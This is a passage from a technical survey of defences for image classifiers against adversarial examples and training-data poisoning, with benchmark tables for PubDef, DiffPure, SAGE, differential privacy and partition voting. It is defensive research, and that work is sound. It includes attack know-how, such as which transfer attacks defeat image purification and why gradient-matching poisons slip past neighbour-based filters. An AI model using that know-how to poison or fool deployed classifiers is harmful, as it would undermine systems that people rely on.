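| Training | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.3 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 85.3 | 68.8 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
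| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

Most of these attacks were not used in training. On ImageNet, the defender trained the model only against projected gradient descent on three surrogates. Accuracy was 70.6% against those three attacks, so the other methods and surrogates lowered accuracy by at most another 7.6 points. On CIFAR-10, attacks built on four surrogates at once did no better than the best attack built on a single surrogate.

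PubDef fails against attacks outside its assumptions. A white-box attack reduced its accuracy to zero. A 1,000-query attack reduced it to 8.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained model. Adding random noise to every input raised PubDef's accuracy under the query attack to 79.8% but lowered its accuracy on unattacked images to 88.9%.

Sitawarin and colleagues let the attacker pick the most damaging of the 264 attacks, which is a fairly strict test. But they exclude attackers who train a private surrogate, while acknowledging that a well-funded attacker could train one. Such an attacker could follow the published PubDef recipe to build a close copy of the victim model. The tests also predate MEF and OPS, two of the strongest attacks in the 2026 benchmark.

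### Cleaning the image first

Some defences try to remove the attacker's changes from an image before it reaches the classifier, without changing the classifier itself. DiffPure adds noise to the image and then reconstructs it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures by removing a little at a time. The method relies on the noise obscuring the attacker's changes while leaving enough of the picture to reconstruct. Adding more noise would erase more of both the attack and the object.

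Wang and colleagues tested DiffPure and four other defences in their 2026 benchmark. HGD and NRP use networks trained to remove adversarial changes. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. The fourth is an adversarially trained model. The table gives the percentage of images that each defended model misclassified when the attacks used ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

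| Untargeted attack | Adversarial training | HGD | Randomised smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 40.0 | 8.8 | 26.8 | 53.1 | 15.8 |
| Plain iteration | 39.7 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| Momentum | 40.6 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| Random resizing (DIM) | 41.4 | 42.0 | 28.8 | 58.3 | 19.9 |
| Flat regions (MEF) | 47.6 | 86.7 | 41.2 | 81.6 | 44.3 |
| Modified surrogate (DRA) | 70.8 | 93.2 | 85.7 | 86.4 | 75.3 |
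| Random transformations (OPS) | 60.9 | 98.1 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

The adversarially trained model misclassifies 39.7% of images under plain iteration, but it would probably get nearly all of those wrong even if they were unaltered. The benchmark's success rates include such mistakes, and it doesn't give the defended models' error rates on unaltered images. It cites Wong and colleagues as the source of this model. Their ImageNet models misclassify 39.1% of unaltered images when trained with ε = 2/255 and 44.6% when trained with ε = 4/255. The benchmark doesn't specify which one it used, but the first fits the 39.7% better.

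If it was the first, plain iteration added less than one percentage point of error and OPS added about 22. OPS would then have fooled the model on roughly 36% of the images it normally classifies correctly. This is an estimate because the benchmark uses a different selection of 1,000 photographs. The attacks also used ε = 16/255, eight times the bound in that model's training, so the test is weak evidence of how well adversarial training works within its intended limits.

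DiffPure's figure under plain iteration is low, so its error rate on the unaltered photographs can't be much above 8.7%. Cleaning therefore reduces accuracy only slightly on this set, but it requires running an image generator for every input.

DiffPure gives almost no protection against OPS, which succeeded 88.9% of the time with DiffPure and 90.6% to 98.8% of the time on the undefended models that weren't its surrogate. The random perturbations in OPS may make its changes more likely to survive added noise. TIM, an attack that smooths its gradient, transfers less well than DIM to undefended models but fooled DiffPure 32.3% of the time, compared with 19.9% for DIM, which also suggests that the kind of change matters. An attacker using OPS or TIM didn't need to know that the victim used DiffPure. A defence that works against older transfer attacks can therefore fail against a newer one that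 nobody designed to defeat it.

Targeted attacks mostly fail against these defences. L2T, the best targeted method on undefended models, produced the chosen label for 86.8% of images against HGD but for less than 3% against each of the other four. OPS is the exception, with rates between 36% and 70% on all five defended models. These rates are surprising because OPS reached only 13.0% on an undefended vision transformer, and Wang and colleagues conclude that all the targeted attacks in this group did poorly against defences. The OPS figures may include any wrong answer instead of only the chosen one, so they are weak evidence that targeted attacks can overcome these defences.

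### Filtering out poisoned images

A defender who suspects poisoning can try to remove the poisoned images before training. Deep k-NN compares each training image with its nearest neighbours in feature space and removes it if most of them have a different label. This method suits feature collision attacks, because a poisoned image labelled "dog" but with the features of a fish has mostly fish as neighbours.

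Gradient matching leaves no such clue, because it doesn't move the poisons' features towards those of the target image. A poisoned image of a dog can keep the features of a dog and have other dog images as its neighbours.

In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) compared several filters on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons among the 50,000 training images. For ε = 16/255, the table shows how many poisons each filter found and, after the slash, how many images it removed in total.

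| Filter | Feature collision | Bullseye Polytope | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 85 / 273 | 176 / 363 | 39 / 225 |
| EPIC | 454 / 9,190 | 481 / 9,237 | 60 / 20,174 |
| Meta-Sift | 42 / 1,000 | 84 / 1,000 | 51 / 1,000 |
| SAGE | 497 / 769 | 496 / 832 | 480 / 897 |

EPIC removes images whose gradients are unlike those of other images. Against gradient matching, it removed 20,174 images but caught only 60 poisons, while removing the same number at random would have caught about 200. This is possibly because the attack gives the poisons similar gradients, so they don't look isolated.

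The number of poisons each filter found is better evidence of how well it works than the attack's success rate after filtering. With ε = 8/255, gradient matching succeeded 75% of the time without a filter and 10% of the time after Deep k-NN had removed 205 images, only 19 of them poisons. But the model's accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 94.9% to 89.7%, and it fell by a similar amount with every other filter. Removing 0.4% of the training set should hardly affect accuracy, so Han and colleagues may have trained the filtered models differently from the unfiltered ones, which could also have weakened the attack.

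Their own filter, SAGE, starts with a few images that someone has already checked. The standard set has 20 clean images, two from each class, and two confirmed poisons. A feature extractor trained on other pictures measures the cosine similarity s_ij between each unchecked image i and each checked image j. SAGE then computes the score

Σ_j exp(τ · s_ij) · g_j / Σ_j exp(τ · s_ij)

where g_j is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and τ controls how much the most similar images dominate. If the two poisons contribute 6 to the lower sum and the 20 clean images contribute 2, the score is 6/8 = 0.75. SAGE removes every image with a score of at least 0.5.

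In all the CIFAR-10 tests of targeted poisoning, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons and removed no more than 2% of the training set. It was less effective against four clean-label backdoors, which succeeded 90% to 94% of the time without a defence and 13% to 46% of the time with SAGE. Another filter, FLARE, reduced these rates to between 5% and 10%, but left the models with only 46% to 55% accuracy on ordinary images.

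The two confirmed poisons give SAGE a large advantage, and a defender may not have any confirmed poisons. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of clean-label poisons. They suggest that investigations of earlier attacks could supply examples, but this wouldn't help against the first attack. Their experiments used seven existing attacks, none designed to evade SAGE. They also discuss an attacker who makes the poisons look less like the confirmed ones or more like clean images, and argue that this would be difficult.

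### Limiting the influence of each image

A defender can also limit how much any training image affects the model, without trying to identify the poisons. Differential privacy was designed to stop a trained model from revealing whether a particular record was in its training data. In the usual version for neural networks, each update uses

(1/B) · (Σ_i g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + random noise)

in place of the ordinary gradient. Here B is the number of images in the batch, g_i is the gradient for image i, and C is the greatest length that any one gradient may have. The limit stops a single image from dominating an update, and the noise hides what remains of its influence.

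In its simplest form, differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one training image multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^a, where lower values of a mean stronger privacy. With P changes, the factor is at most e^(a·P). Suppose a = 1 and a model trained on clean data has a 1% chance of misreading the target image. If the attacker adds three poisons, the factor is e³ ≈ 20, so the chance can't exceed about 20%. With 500 poisons, the bound is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

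The noise added in differentially private training may still help where the guarantee doesn't apply, because gradient matching depends on many small weight updates in the same direction. Geiping and colleagues found that differential privacy was the only existing defence that partly worked against their gradient-matching attack. But keeping the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points, because the noise also obscures what the model learns from clean images.

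### Taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the attacker makes the poisons. The defender divides the training set into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on each new image. A hash of each training image determines its part, so inserting or removing one image doesn't move any others, as it could if the defender divided a numbered list. Each insertion or removal therefore affects only one part and at most one model's vote.

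Suppose 250 models vote on a picture. "Bird" gets 150 votes, "aeroplane" gets 61, and the remaining 39 votes go to other classes. The most harmful thing one inserted or removed image can do is turn a vote for "bird" into a vote for "aeroplane", which reduces the lead by two. After 44 such changes, the count is

150 − 44 = 106 for "bird" and 61 + 44 = 105 for "aeroplane"

so the answer is still "bird". A 45th change could reverse the result. In general, the answer is safe from any number of changes smaller than half the lead. This holds even if the attacker knows all the training data, every model and exactly how the vote works. It doesn't guarantee that the answer was right in the first place.

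Altering a training image counts as two changes, because it removes one image and inserts another. The hash may put the altered image in a different part, so the alteration can affect two models. The guarantee in the example therefore covers 22 altered images.

On real data, the guarantees are much smaller. *Deep Partition Aggregation* reports that at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images were safe from up to nine inserted or removed training images. For a collection of German traffic signs, the limit was 20. Altering an image counts as one removal and one insertion, so nine changes cover only four altered images, whereas gradient matching typically alters 500 on CIFAR-10. The vote might withstand more poisoned images in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

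The guarantee is stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Because the images can be trusted, every model can learn from all of them without using the labels, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. This version protected at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against more than 300 changed labels, but it gives no protection against clean-label poisons.

Accuracy falls because the training data is divided among the models. A guarantee against nine changes requires a lead of more than 18 votes, so there must be at least 19 models. With 19, each model learns from about 2,600 CIFAR-10 images on average. For comparison, Fowl and colleagues' network was 82% accurate when trained on 5,000 of these images, against about 94% for the full set. Voting can correct some of the individual models' mistakes, but a stronger guarantee requires more models, each trained on less data.

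Later work has improved this trade-off only a little. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) lets the parts overlap in a planned way, which raised the share of test images with a guarantee by at most 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on the traffic signs, with the same accuracy on ordinary images. Another method, bagging, trains each model on a random sample of the data and gives a guarantee that holds with a certain probability.

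*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't fool models trained without poisoned images. That condition may fail for the strongest backdoors. Eminence's trigger, for example, may partly work as an ordinary adversarial example. A limit on the number of poisoned training images can't protect against that part of the attack.
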